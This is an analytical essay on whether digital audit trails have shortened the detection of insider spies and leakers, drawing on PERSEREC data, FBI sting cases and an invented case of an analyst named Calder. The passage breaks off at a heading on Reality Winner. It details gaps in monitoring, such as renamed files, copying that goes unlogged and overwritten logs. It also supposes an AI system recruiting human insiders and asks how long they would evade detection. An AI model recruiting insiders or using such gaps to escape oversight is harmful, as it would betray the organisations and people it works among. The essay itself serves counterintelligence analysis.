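# Have digital audit trails shortened the detection of insider spies and leakers?

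## What audit trails record and what counts as detection

An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to an organisation's information. Some insiders pass that information to a foreign intelligence service, a competitor or a journalist, and the organisation then has to discover that this has happened and who did it. This has taken anywhere from weeks to decades. John Walker betrayed the US Navy for 20 years before his arrest in 1985 (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for about thirty years from 1978. Some recent insiders were caught much sooner. FBI agents questioned Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, less than four weeks after she printed a classified report (Garrick, 2017, *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*). Jack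 Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, was caught after about fourteen months, based on dates in the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a jury convicted of spying for China, was caught within months.

The usual explanation for the difference is that computers now record who opened, copied or printed each file. A paper file in a Cold War safe might have had a sign-out sheet, but the sheet didn't show who had photographed the pages.

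### What the records hold

NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an audit trail as a record of who has accessed a computer system and what operations they performed in a given period. An audit trail consists of logs, which contain one entry for each event. A standard US security control, which appears in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires each entry to show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved.

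In an invented example, Ruth Calder, an analyst at a defence agency, wants a twelve-page secret report titled *Harbour Survey 14*. At 9.40 on a Monday she types "port fuel storage" into the agency's document search. She opens the report at 9.43, copies the text of three pages into a blank document, saves it as "notes" and prints it at 16.50. Half an hour later she walks out with the printed sheets inside a newspaper.

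The access log for that morning records her login, her search if the search tool keeps its queries, and her opening of the report, each with her account name, her workstation and the time. The entries don't show why she opened the report, and if fuel storage is part of her field, they look like those of every colleague who read it for work. The copying may leave no entry, because a document store can record that a user opened a file without recording what the user then did with the text on the screen.

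The print log records her account, the time that afternoon, the size of the job and the file name, "notes". An investigator who later searches the log for *Harbour Survey 14* will therefore not find her. Real suspects have allegedly tried similar methods. In October 2025 prosecutors alleged, in the Justice Department's *Government Employee Arrested for Unlawful Retention of National Defense Information*, that Ashley Tellis, a State Department adviser, renamed a classified file, printed parts of it under the new name and then deleted the renamed copy. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, the FBI agent Johnson (2026) alleges that Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a government contractor, pasted screenshots of intelligence reports into unmarked Word documents and printed those.

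A typical print system stores only a file's name, its size and the time of printing, but The Intercept (2026) reported that Perez-Lugones's employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages. Administrators can switch on this option in commercial print software. With page copies, investigators can match a print job to a leak much more closely. Johnson says that one of the screenshots cropped a list of four bullet points so that one was illegible, and the *Washington Post* article that followed quoted the other three.

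User activity monitoring goes further than either log. It means software and staff that record and review what individual users do on a network, and US agencies use it on classified systems. *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), describes the minimum. An agency must be able to capture keystrokes, the full content of applications such as e-mail and chat, and images of the screen. It must also be able to follow a document after its name or location has changed (file shadowing), and to attribute all of this to a specific user. On a network with these capabilities, Calder's typed search, the pasted paragraphs and the link between *Harbour Survey 14* and "notes" would all be stored by Monday evening.

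Companies have their own data-loss monitoring tools, which check files being sent to a memory stick, a private e-mail account, a cloud folder or a printer. The tool compares each file with a set of rules, then logs the transfer, warns someone or blocks it. A rule that searches page headers for the word "secret" would miss Calder, because she copied only the body of the text, but one that compares passages with the text of protected documents might stop the job at 16.50.

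No computer record covers the newspaper. The door system may register her badge at 17.20, at the same minute as on any other Monday.

### The stages of a case

A case like Calder's has four stages: the first betrayal, the first suspicion, the identification of the person, and the arrest. The undetected period runs from the first betrayal until anyone responsible for security suspects that one has occurred. Attribution time runs from when a betrayal is known to have occurred until the person who did it is identified.

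Suppose Calder gives the three pages to a foreign officer on the Monday evening, day 0, then takes other reports, the last on day 540. On day 560 an allied intelligence service warns her agency that a foreign navy has passages from *Harbour Survey 14*. Security staff search the stored records and identify her as the suspect on day 595. Agents watch her to gather evidence and arrest her on day 680. A press officer, a prosecutor and a historian could each correctly give a different "time to detection".

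| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First betrayal | First suspicion | 560 |
| Last theft | First suspicion | 20 |
| First suspicion | Identification | 35 |
| First suspicion | Arrest | 120 |
| First betrayal | Arrest | 680 |

Without the audit trail, the allied warning still arrives on day 560, but investigators have to interview everyone who could have seen the report, and they need two years instead of five weeks to name her. She is arrested on day 1,375. The audit trail cuts her career as a spy roughly in half, but she goes undetected for 560 days either way. A shorter time from first betrayal to arrest therefore doesn't prove that anyone notices betrayal sooner.

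Real cases are harder to date than Calder's. Prosecutors can date the start of the activity only from the earliest act they can prove, so Johnson writes that Perez-Lugones had searched for reports without authorisation "since at least October 2025". An undetected period based on court records is therefore a minimum. The date of first suspicion is also easy to get wrong. A colleague who complains that Calder reads too far outside her field does not yet suspect a betrayal, and a warning on a monitoring screen does not end the undetected period until someone responsible reads it and takes it seriously.

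The allegations against Perez-Lugones provide actual intervals. The first print job that Johnson cites was on 28 October 2025, and the *Washington Post* published material from it three days later. The FBI had him under physical surveillance by 12 December, 45 days after the print job, and arrested him on 8 January 2026, 72 days after it. He allegedly opened another classified report on the day of his arrest, so the alleged losses continued for almost four weeks while agents were following him. The Justice Department later announced his indictment on five counts of unlawful transmission and one of unlawful retention.

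### The trigger and the evidence

The trigger is the event that first alerts the authorities, and the evidence is what they gather afterwards to identify and convict the person. In Calder's case the trigger was a warning from an ally, and every log entry was evidence. Her trial would give the impression that the logs were the trigger. Prosecutors would take the jury through the search at 9.40 and the print job at 16.50, and they might never mention the ally, because doing so would endanger the ally's own source.

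This skews what outsiders can learn from court files. Garrick and Johnson each state that their affidavits contain only enough to establish probable cause, the legal threshold for a warrant, and omit other things they know. Log entries help establish probable cause, but an affidavit often doesn't need to include what triggered the investigation. Garrick does give the trigger in Winner's case, explaining that her agency began its audit only after a news outlet had sent it a copy of the report. The order of events is less clear in Perez-Lugones's case. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site for people with security clearances, credits his employer with detecting the activity. But a national newspaper quoted a top secret report within three days of the first print job, where anyone at the agency concerned could have read it, and the dates alone don't show whether the detection or the article came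 first.

An audit trail can support a retrospective audit or a proactive alert. A retrospective audit is a search of stored records after something else has pointed to a breach, and it shortens attribution time. A proactive alert is a warning that monitoring produces before any outside sign of a breach. Only a proactive alert can shorten the undetected period.

Searching after the fact is by far the easier of the two tasks. Once Calder's agency knows that *Harbour Survey 14* is in foreign hands, it can search the logs for that one document. It might find that 31 people opened the report and that five of them printed something on the same day. Before it learns this, the agency has no document to start from and has to pick her print job out of all the others. If 5,000 employees each print ten times a day, the print log gains 50,000 entries daily. A rule that flags only one job in a thousand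 still produces 50 alerts a day, or about 12,500 in a working year, nearly all of them for legitimate work.

The log-management guide of NIST (2021), whose text dates from 2006, says that organisations often treat log analysis as "reactive", something to do after they have found a problem by other means. It adds that administrators tend to give the work low priority, lack training and good tools for it, and find it boring. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft replacement, note that many organisations were only starting to think about log management when the 2006 text was written. Their draft presents continuous monitoring as a way to find incidents shortly after they occur, and separately lists the use of logs in later investigations. It is planning guidance and does not measure how often monitoring finds an insider first.

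Even a retrospective audit can fail. NIST's older guide warns that many logs have a maximum size, for instance the 10,000 most recent events, and overwrite old entries once full. By day 560 the entry for Calder's first print job may no longer exist. One log may identify only the machine and another only the user, and clocks that differ by a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of two events. These problems matter far more to an agency that learns of a leak after a year and a half than to one that learns of it within a week.

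### The argument to be tested

The usual explanation, together with the forecast that people draw from it, has four premises:

1. Organisations now catch insiders sooner than they did during the Cold War.
2. Audit trails are the reason.
3. The gain extends to insiders who stay covert.
4. A person whom an AI system has recruited should therefore expect a short undetected period.

Showing that organisations catch insiders sooner requires the start and end dates of many cases from different decades, and two things distort the comparison. The first is right truncation. A spy who began in 2020 and lasts twenty years will not appear in the data until 2040, so the recent cases recorded so far are disproportionately short. The second is stings, in which undercover officers pose as the foreign service that a suspect wants to reach. A suspect who only ever deals with the FBI has almost no career as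 a spy, so a rise in stings would lower the average career length even if nobody caught active spies any faster.

The main evidence on whether audit trails explain faster detection is how each case began. A case that began with a proactive alert fully supports the claim. If a retrospective audit identified the culprit after a tip, the records can be credited only with faster attribution after that tip. Cases that began with a defector, a newspaper article or a suspicious colleague point to other causes. Comparisons between workplaces with and without monitoring would be stronger evidence than any single case, but agencies have little reason to publish them. Companies are a useful second source because they also monitor their staff and sometimes describe in court how they noticed a theft.

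A public leak ends in publication or open circulation, so the owner sees its own document and can start an audit the same day. In covert espionage, the recipient hides having the information, and the owner may wait for a warning from abroad, as Calder's agency did. The relevant evidence for the claim that audit trails expose covert insiders sooner is how long spies who worked secretly for a foreign service on networked, monitored systems went undetected, and what exposed them. Long undetected periods would count against the claim. Short ones would support it only if monitoring gave the first alarm, and even then the count would omit spies who have never been found.

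An AI-recruited insider is a person with legitimate access whom an AI system has persuaded, paid or deceived into acting for it. If the system does not publish what it receives, the case resembles covert espionage. The forecast of a short undetected period then loses its main support if audit trails do little against covert spies. The period could still be short if the person reports the approach, or if an AI company finds the conversation in its own records. Evidence from human-run espionage can help identify which triggers for detection would still apply when the recruiter is an AI system. A defector from the handler's own service, for example, has no obvious counterpart when the handler is a program. Even detection within thirty days does little to help an organisation that lost everything of value on the first afternoon.

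## How long American spies lasted, from the Cold War to 2015

The longest public series of dates for American spying careers comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Pentagon founded PERSEREC in 1986, the year after John Walker's arrest, to study how the Pentagon vets people for access to secrets. PERSEREC has kept a database of American spies ever since and published reports on the data in 1992, 2002, 2008 and 2017. The 2017 report, by Herbig, covers 209 people and runs to 2015.

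### How PERSEREC chose and coded its cases

Everyone in the database is an American citizen whose case became public. The researchers worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. They did not require a conviction. Herbig includes people who killed themselves before trial or sentencing, defected, died early in the investigation, received immunity or left the service quietly, if there was clear evidence of espionage. She also includes people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power who had collected information for it.

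Several coders filled in the database over the years, using a detailed codebook. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) separated out the people whom the authorities intercepted before anything changed hands. They grouped everyone else by the length of their spying careers: less than one year, one to 4.9 years, and five years or more.

The 2017 report divides the 209 people into three cohorts by the year each began spying rather than the year of arrest. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in April 2008, belongs to the 1947–1979 cohort because he started passing information to Israel in June 1979. Herbig grouped them this way to study what led people to spy at a given time. The grouping also suits a study of detection, but a cohort is never complete, because people who began spying decades ago can still be discovered.

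| Cohort | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied for under 1 year | Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | Spied for 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
| Began 1990–2015 (67 people) | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% to 26% and then to 18%. Herbig calls this "a heartening finding for counterespionage", and it appears to support the claim that organisations catch insiders sooner.

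The numbers are small, however. If five more people in the latest cohort had lasted five years, the share who did so would match that of the 1980s. The mix of offences also changed. About 95% of the people in each of the two older cohorts committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which is passing or trying to pass protected national security information to a foreign government. In the latest cohort the figure is 78%, because prosecutors had begun to bring more cases over leaks to the press, illegal exports and stolen trade secrets. A leaker whose material appears in a newspaper within weeks lowers the average career length, even if secret agents last as long as they did before.

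The table also measures whole spying careers, which can outlast the undetected period by several years, as the case of Aldrich Ames shows.

### Walker, Chin and Ames

John Walker sold the US Navy's cryptographic secrets to the Soviet Union. Herbig's list of cases dates his spying from January 1968 to his arrest on 20 May 1985, a little over 17 years, although the preface to the same report gives 20. Taylor and Snow (1997) report in *Cold War Spies* that his former wife told the FBI about him. Within two weeks of his arrest, her report had also led the FBI to arrest his son Michael, his brother Arthur and Jerry Whitworth, another Navy man, who had been spying for ten years.

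The Navy did have one kind of record on men like Walker, their security vetting files, but such files did little to expose active spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who were screened while spying and kept their clearances. They add that vetting is not designed to find espionage already under way.

Larry Wu-tai Chin, who worked for the CIA, lasted almost twice as long. Herbig dates his work for China from 1952 to his arrest on 22 November 1985, which makes it one of the longest careers on her list. By the usual account, the Americans learned that China had an agent in their ranks from Yu Qiangsheng, a Chinese intelligence officer who later defected. Better CIA records might have helped identify Chin after that tip, but for about three decades before it, nobody had a reason to search them.

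Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. His career therefore lasted almost nine years, but he was not undetected for all of them. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI was looking for a Soviet agent inside the CIA as early as 1987. It dropped the search in 1989, resumed it in 1991, identified Ames in March 1993 and then spent nearly a year gathering evidence for a trial. (Their article also says in one place that Ames began in 1991, which cannot be right if the FBI was hunting for him four years earlier.)

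| Stage of the Ames case | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected period | April 1985 to 1987 at the latest | about 2 years |
| Attribution time | 1987 to March 1993 | about 6 years |
| Gathering evidence | March 1993 to February 1994 | 11 months |

For most of his time as a spy, the CIA knew that it was losing its Soviet sources but could not work out who was betraying them. A reliable list of everyone who had opened the files on the lost agents, checked after the losses, might have shortened the search by years.

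The records that did point to Ames were financial. Taylor and Snow note that he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning $62,000 a year. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 inquiry into the case, CIA officers eventually compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official and found that the deposits followed the meetings.

Even a quick audit would have come too late for most of Ames's victims. The same committee reported that at a lunch on 13 June 1985, about two months after he began spying, he gave that official a bundle of documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. Taylor and Snow attribute at least ten deaths to his spying, and much of that harm came from this one handover.

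These three men are famous for how long they lasted, so they are not typical of their time. Twenty of the 68 people in the earliest cohort lasted less than a year, even though there was no digital audit trail to expose them.

### The fall that came before the logs

The first drop in the table, from 37% to 26%, came too early for audit trails to explain much of it. A person who began spying between 1980 and 1989 had to stop within five years, by 1994 at the latest, to stay out of the five-year category. Government offices had some computers by then, but logging across whole networks was not yet common. As late as 2006, many organisations were only starting to think about how to manage their logs.

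The way the US government pursued spies also changed in those years. For much of the early Cold War, it preferred to remove them quietly, because a trial could reveal the secrets it was meant to protect. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a secret 1954 agreement under which the CIA alone decided whether to refer its own employees to the Justice Department. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. The Carter administration then began to prosecute spies openly, and the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 let judges protect secret evidence at trial. According to the Reagan administration, the number of people working on counterespionage doubled between 1981 and 1985.

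Congress had also passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. It set up a secret court that could authorise wiretaps against foreign agents. Taylor and Snow give this law much of the credit for the arrests of the 1980s. Between 1965 and 1974, Attorneys General had approved an average of 177 warrantless national security wiretaps a year, and courts sometimes rejected the resulting evidence. From 1980 to 1994, the new court approved an average of 530 a year.

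It is harder to show that those orders sped up detection, because Taylor and Snow's totals do not separate wiretaps on suspects from wiretaps on foreign embassies. A wiretap on an embassy can expose a spy nobody suspected, because it picks up strangers who call to offer secrets, while a wiretap on a suspect helps build a case against someone investigators have already noticed. Taylor and Snow find that the share of spies caught on their first attempt rose from 23% before 1978 to 38% afterwards, which fits the large number of interceptions in Herbig's 1980s cohort.

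The change in prosecution policy instead altered which spies appear in the data. Herbig and Wiskoff call it the main factor in the apparent peaks and valleys of American espionage. A CIA officer who spied for six months in 1960 and whose employer quietly eased him out is probably missing from the 1947–1979 cohort. If many of the missing spies had short careers, the 37% is too high and part of the improvement since then is an illusion. But the missing cases could equally include long careers, and no public source shows which were more common.

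### What right truncation does to the recent figures

The second drop, from 26% to 18%, came in the years when audit trails spread. Right truncation also affects this drop the most, because PERSEREC's data end in 2015, only three years after some of the latest cohort began spying.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that four people start spying every year for 25 years, 100 in all. Investigators' skill never changes, so every active spy has the same chance of being caught each year, and the average spy goes undetected for eight years. Undetected periods then follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of spies who last longer than *t* years is e^(−t/8). At the end of the 25 years, a researcher counts everyone who has been caught.

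1. The share of all spies who last more than five years is e^(−5/8) = 0.535, or about 54 of the 100.
2. If a spy started *w* years before the count, the chance that investigators have found him by then is 1 − e^(−w/8). Averaged over every *w* from 0 to 25, this is 1 − (8/25) × (1 − e^(−25/8)) = 1 − 0.32 × 0.956 = 0.694. The researcher therefore sees about 69 people.
3. To be counted as a long career, a spy must have started more than five years before the count and been found after his fifth year. The chance of this is e^(−5/8) − e^(−w/8) for each *w* above 5. Averaged over all 100 people, it is [20 × 0.535 − 8 × (0.535 − 0.044)] / 25 = 0.271, or about 27 people.
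4. The share of long careers among the people whom the researcher sees is 27.1 / 69.4 = 0.39.

The researcher reports that 39% of spies lasted more than five years, but the true figure is 54%. The count leaves out 31 people who were still spying at the time, about 26 of whom will pass the five-year mark before anyone finds them. A researcher who waited another forty years would get very close to 54%. Comparing that older, nearly complete cohort with a recent one would wrongly suggest that detection had become much faster.

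Real spying careers vary more in length than this. Many last weeks, a few last decades, and truncation removes almost all of the very long ones. Herbig lists start and arrest dates for all 209 people, so we can work out how the cut-off would have affected the earliest cohort. If we count from start to arrest, and assume the middle of the year where she gives no month, 29 of its 68 members (43%) lasted at least five years. (Her table has 25, presumably because some had stopped spying before their arrest.) The same method gives 12 of 67 (18%) for the 1990–2015 cohort.

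If people with the same 68 career lengths had started at random dates between 1990 and 2015, a record that closed at the end of 2015 would almost certainly include a one-year career. A 13-year career would have an even chance of appearing, because only people who started in the first half of the period could have completed one by then. A career as long as Walker's 17 years would have one chance in three, and one as long as Chin's 33 years would have none. On average, the record would include about 37 short careers and 11 long ones, with the long ones making up about 24% of the total.

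Truncation alone would therefore have reduced the share from 43% to about 24%, roughly three-quarters of the drop to the 18% calculated from Herbig's dates. The remaining gap is about four people in a cohort of 67, which chance or the extra leak and export cases could explain.

Earlier editions of the report show that cases discovered late were added over time. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) contains the same table with data to 2007.

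| Careers of 5 years or more | 2008 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Began 1947–1979 | 23 of 66 (35%) | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Began 1980–1989 | 15 of 70 (21%) | 19 of 74 (26%) |
| Began 1990 or later | 7 of 37 (19%) | 12 of 67 (18%) |

The older cohorts grew by six people between the two editions, all in the category of careers lasting five years or more. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who were arrested in 2009, belong to the 1980s cohort, as does Marta Velazquez, whom Herbig names as an earlier spy who came to light only after 2008. A comparison of the cohorts in 2008 would therefore have made the 1980s spies seem easier to catch than they turned out to be. The 2008 edition warned that its figures for the latest cohort might change as more cases emerged.

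The last line of the comparison points the other way. The observation period for the latest cohort grew from 17 years to 26, so its share of long careers should have risen, from about 17% to 24% if its careers were as long as the earliest cohort's. The share instead went from 19% to 18%. Faster detection would keep the share flat, but so would the new kinds of case added to the database between the editions. Herbig says that leaks, export violations and similar offences made up a higher proportion of it by 2015. The series is consistent with a modest improvement since 1990, but it is too small and too mixed to establish one.

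### Cases since 2015

PERSEREC does not appear to have published a later edition. Small Wars Journal, an online military magazine, was still using the 2017 edition when it reposted Herbig's report in September 2025.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) uses a newer and much larger dataset of 1,485 people identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Its total cannot extend PERSEREC's table, because it includes spies against private organisations as well as the government, and because the study examined the risk from immigration, not the length of spying careers. It does show how few spies the table covers, with only 67 who began after 1989. A modest change in which offences count as espionage could obscure any trend in so small a group.

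Anyone who started by 2015 and was still spying undiscovered in 2021 had lasted more than five years, so discovering any such person would raise Herbig's latest figure. Seven such discoveries would give the 1990–2015 cohort 19 long careers among 74 people, the same as the 1980s cohort. Twenty would raise the share of long careers to 37%, level with the early Cold War.

Spying careers that began after 2015 can have lasted at most about ten years so far. As of October 2026, nobody who started spying in 2022 or later can have reached five years, however good or bad the monitoring was.

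## How FBI stings make detection look faster

When a suspect sells secrets only to an undercover FBI agent, the FBI decides how long his recorded spying lasts.

### How a sting runs

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The division looks for employees who might betray secrets. In March 2025 he wrote to a friendly foreign government offering classified documents. ClearanceJobs, citing *The Washington Post*, names the country as Germany. He attached photographs of two government identity cards, with his name and face blacked out, to prove his position.

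The investigation began when the country told the United States about the offer. The sender, Laatsch, was easy to identify. He had left other details visible on one of the cards, according to court records quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as a representative of the foreign government.

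The FBI then arranged a controlled handover, in which the suspect unknowingly delivers real secrets to the FBI. Over three days at the end of April, Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his socks and the bottom of his lunch box. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia, and the FBI collected it.

The FBI now had classified documents from Laatsch but did not arrest him for another four weeks. Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) reports that the agent said in mid-May that he was ready to receive more. Laatsch copied further documents between 15 and 27 May. On 29 May he sat down with a laptop at a picnic table the agent had chosen, sent more than 20 documents, and was arrested the same day.

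A second handover strengthens a prosecution because it makes it harder for the defendant to call the first one an impulse, but it also delays the arrest. Laatsch was arrested two to three months after his offer. If the agent had asked for a third delivery in July, the gap would have been four months or more, even though the FBI would have learned of the offer on the same day in March.

System records seem to have added little. Logs could show which documents Laatsch opened, but not that he was copying them into a notebook. He told the agent that many of them took him 40 to 60 minutes each to copy, which would look much like slow reading in a log. Office cameras did film him writing notes and hiding them. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer who writes for ClearanceJobs, says it is not clear whether the cameras were already there or someone installed them to watch Laatsch.

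Laatsch thought his job protected him. On 10 May he told the agent that his colleagues could hardly investigate him in secret, because they would have to change his system permissions and he would notice. The FBI had been investigating him for at least five weeks by then. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

### PERSEREC's figures without the interceptions

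Each cohort's total in PERSEREC's table includes people whom the authorities intercepted before they passed anything. These people had no real spying career to measure, but counting them lowers the share of long careers. They presumably include suspects who, like Laatsch, gave secrets only to the FBI. Leaving out everyone who was intercepted changes what Herbig's figures show.

| Cohort | People who passed information | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more | 5 years or more, with interceptions included |
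|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began 1947–1979 | 62 | 14 (23%) | 23 (37%) | 25 (40%) | 37% |
| Began 1980–1989 | 45 | 10 (22%) | 16 (36%) | 19 (42%) | 26% |
| Began 1990–2015 | 48 | 14 (29%) | 22 (46%) | 12 (25%) | 18% |

The fall in the 1980s disappears when only people who managed to pass information are counted. Among them, those who began in the 1980s lasted about as long as those who began earlier, and the two cohorts match closely in every category. Interceptions rose from 9% of the cohort to 39%, which accounts for the whole drop from 37% to 26%.

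The later fall in the share who lasted five years remains, from 42% in the 1980s cohort to 25% in the latest one. At the 1980s rate, about 20 of the latest cohort's 48 members would have lasted five years, instead of 12. But right truncation still affects this fall.

Herbig links the interceptions of the 1980s to younger enlisted servicemen who volunteered as spies for money and usually failed. Of the 72 people in that cohort whose method is known, 28 (39%) began by contacting a foreign embassy, compared with 13 of 56 (23%) in the latest cohort. The press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of such embassies and tries to tap their telephones. This surveillance does not depend on whether a volunteer's employer keeps logs.

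Interceptions and stings only partly overlap. The authorities can intercept someone without an undercover agent, for example after a colleague reports a theft. A sting suspect may also have passed information to a real foreign government before the FBI stepped in, which keeps him in the recalculated table. Herbig's table has no separate line for stings, so the recalculation cannot remove them all.

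A sting can also make an old theft look recent. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, retired early in 1989 and took home a cache of classified documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes. He offered to sell them for $100,000 five times during an FBI sting, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison in April 1996. His spying was probably brief if counted from his first offer to the FBI, but the documents had been missing since the 1980s.

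### Justice, Toebbe and Dalke

Among the sting cases here, Gregory Justice's comes closest to one in which computer monitoring raised the first suspicion. Justice built and tested satellites for a defence contractor in Los Angeles County. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Lee (2016), draws on recordings in which Justice described his first approach to Russia. He said that in about September 2015 he had posted a satellite schematic, with no return address, to an officer at the Russian embassy, and had telephoned a week later to ask whether it had arrived.

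In November 2015 his employer's monitoring software recorded him plugging in a memory stick that held five folders with the same names as folders of satellite drawings on the company's network. In January 2016 agents searched his car with a court's permission and found the addresses of Russian diplomatic offices. On 10 February a hidden microphone in the car recorded him phoning to ask for the naval attaché and offer more material. An undercover agent left him a voicemail two days later.

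Lee does not explain how the FBI first learned of Justice. The contractor may have noticed the memory stick without being prompted and called the FBI, which would make this a proactive alert. But the dates would also fit if the FBI had overheard Justice's telephone call to the embassy two months earlier and then asked the contractor to watch him.

Once the sting was under way, the contractor's records became excellent evidence. The software saved an image of Justice's screen about every six seconds. At 3.59 a.m. on 19 February, it captured a warning that he had inserted an unprotected device, and a minute later a window showed 46 items being copied to it. Justice gave the agent 35 files later that day, and Lee found 17 of them in the screenshots. Lee also found 24 of the 26 files from the next delivery and all 28 from the one after that.

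The FBI also controlled the timing in this case. Lee's complaint is based on a handover on 4 March 2016, but Lee did not swear it until 1 July, 119 days later, after the agent had met Justice twice more. The FBI arrested Justice within days. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in September 2017.

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, went undetected for longer before the sting began. In April 2020 he mailed a sample of submarine secrets to a foreign government, which ClearanceJobs identifies as Brazil. The parcel did not reach the FBI until that December. According to USNI News' *FBI Arrests Navy Nuclear Engineer, Wife Accused of Selling Submarine Secrets* (2021), Toebbe then communicated with undercover agents for about eight months. He left memory cards for them in places the agents had arranged.

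In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Van Tromp (2021) charged Toebbe and his wife Diana on 8 October 2021 with communicating restricted data, the legal term for secret nuclear information. Agents arrested the couple the next day. Public accounts of the case do not credit a system log with exposing Toebbe. Burgess writes that he proudly described how he had evaded the insider-risk programme. A judge sentenced him in November 2022 to more than 19 years in prison.

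Jareh Dalke worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, from 6 June to 1 July 2022. The Justice Department alleged that in August and September, after leaving the agency, he used an encrypted e-mail account to send excerpts from three classified documents to someone he believed was a foreign official. The recipient was an undercover FBI agent. Dalke arranged to hand over more material in Denver, and the FBI arrested him when he arrived on 28 September.

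The NSA's logs could confirm what Dalke had opened in his less than four weeks there, but they could not record the messages he sent from a private account a month after leaving. The public record begins with those messages and does not explain how he and the FBI came into contact. The Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* names Russia as his intended recipient and reports his guilty plea to six counts. A judge sentenced him in April 2024 to nearly 22 years in prison.

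| Suspect | First known offer | Arrest | Offer to arrest | Time in contact with undercover agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Justice | About September 2015 | July 2016 | About 10 months | About 5 months |
| Jonathan Toebbe | April 2020 | October 2021 | 18 months | About 8 months |
| Jareh Dalke | About August 2022 | September 2022 | About 2 months | Up to 2 months |
| Nathan Laatsch | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 to 3 months | About 2 months |

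Dalke and Laatsch were dealing with the FBI for nearly all of the time between offer and arrest, which makes their detection look fast. Their cases show that the FBI can run a sting in a few weeks, but not how long either man could have spied for a real foreign government.

### Harm prevented, and recipients who stay silent

The recalculated table leaves out some of counterintelligence's best results, because stopping someone before he passes anything is better than catching him after a year. If the 29 people intercepted in the 1980s cohort had gone on to spy for as long as the other 45, about 12 of them would have lasted more than five years.

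One of Justice's colleagues reviewed the files from the 4 March handover and told the FBI that one of them contained a way to bypass a satellite system's encryption. Another file described how the system resists jamming. Justice meant both for Russia, but the FBI received them instead. A table that counts only completed spying careers doesn't reflect the benefit of keeping such files from Russia.

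However, the credit belongs mainly to whoever noticed the offer, and in Laatsch's and Toebbe's cases a friendly government reported it. Burgess asks what damage the two men could have done if they had chosen a country that wanted the material. The FBI would then have had no tip and no reason to send an undercover agent. Laatsch's employer would have had to notice on its own that a man with a top secret clearance was reading documents and taking notes.

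Toebbe's parcel comes close to a test of this. A foreign government had his sample from April to December 2020 without the FBI's knowledge, and neither the Navy nor the FBI is known to have suspected him in that time. His betrayal stayed hidden until Brazil, the recipient, told the FBI. The speed of the sting that followed does not show how long he would have gone undetected if Brazil had stayed silent. One case cannot show how well monitoring works in general.

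Stings also work best against volunteers, who have to offer their services to someone. In Herbig's latest cohort, 27 people (41%) were recruited, 16 of them by foreign intelligence services. Recruits already have a recipient, so there is no offer for the FBI to intercept. Investigators need another way to find them, such as a source inside a foreign intelligence service.

Other stings have caught long-serving spies. Undercover agents gathered evidence against Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, the former ambassador Manuel Rocha and the former CIA officer Alexander Ma, all of whom had begun spying about two decades or more before their arrests. Such cases raise the average time to arrest, and the months that agents spend drawing out admissions raise it further. Stings can therefore make detection look slower as well as faster, and an average that combines these cases with Laatsch's depends partly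 on how many would-be spies and how many veterans the FBI pursues in a given decade.

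## What exposed Reality Winner, Jack Teixeira and Kevin Mallory

Reality Winner, Jack Teixeira and Kevin Mallory each gave secrets to a real recipient, and the FBI arrested each of them within about a month of finding out. Unlike the stings, these cases had no undercover agent setting the timetable, so they are a fairer test of the claim that organisations now catch insiders sooner because of audit trails.

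### Winner and the six print jobs

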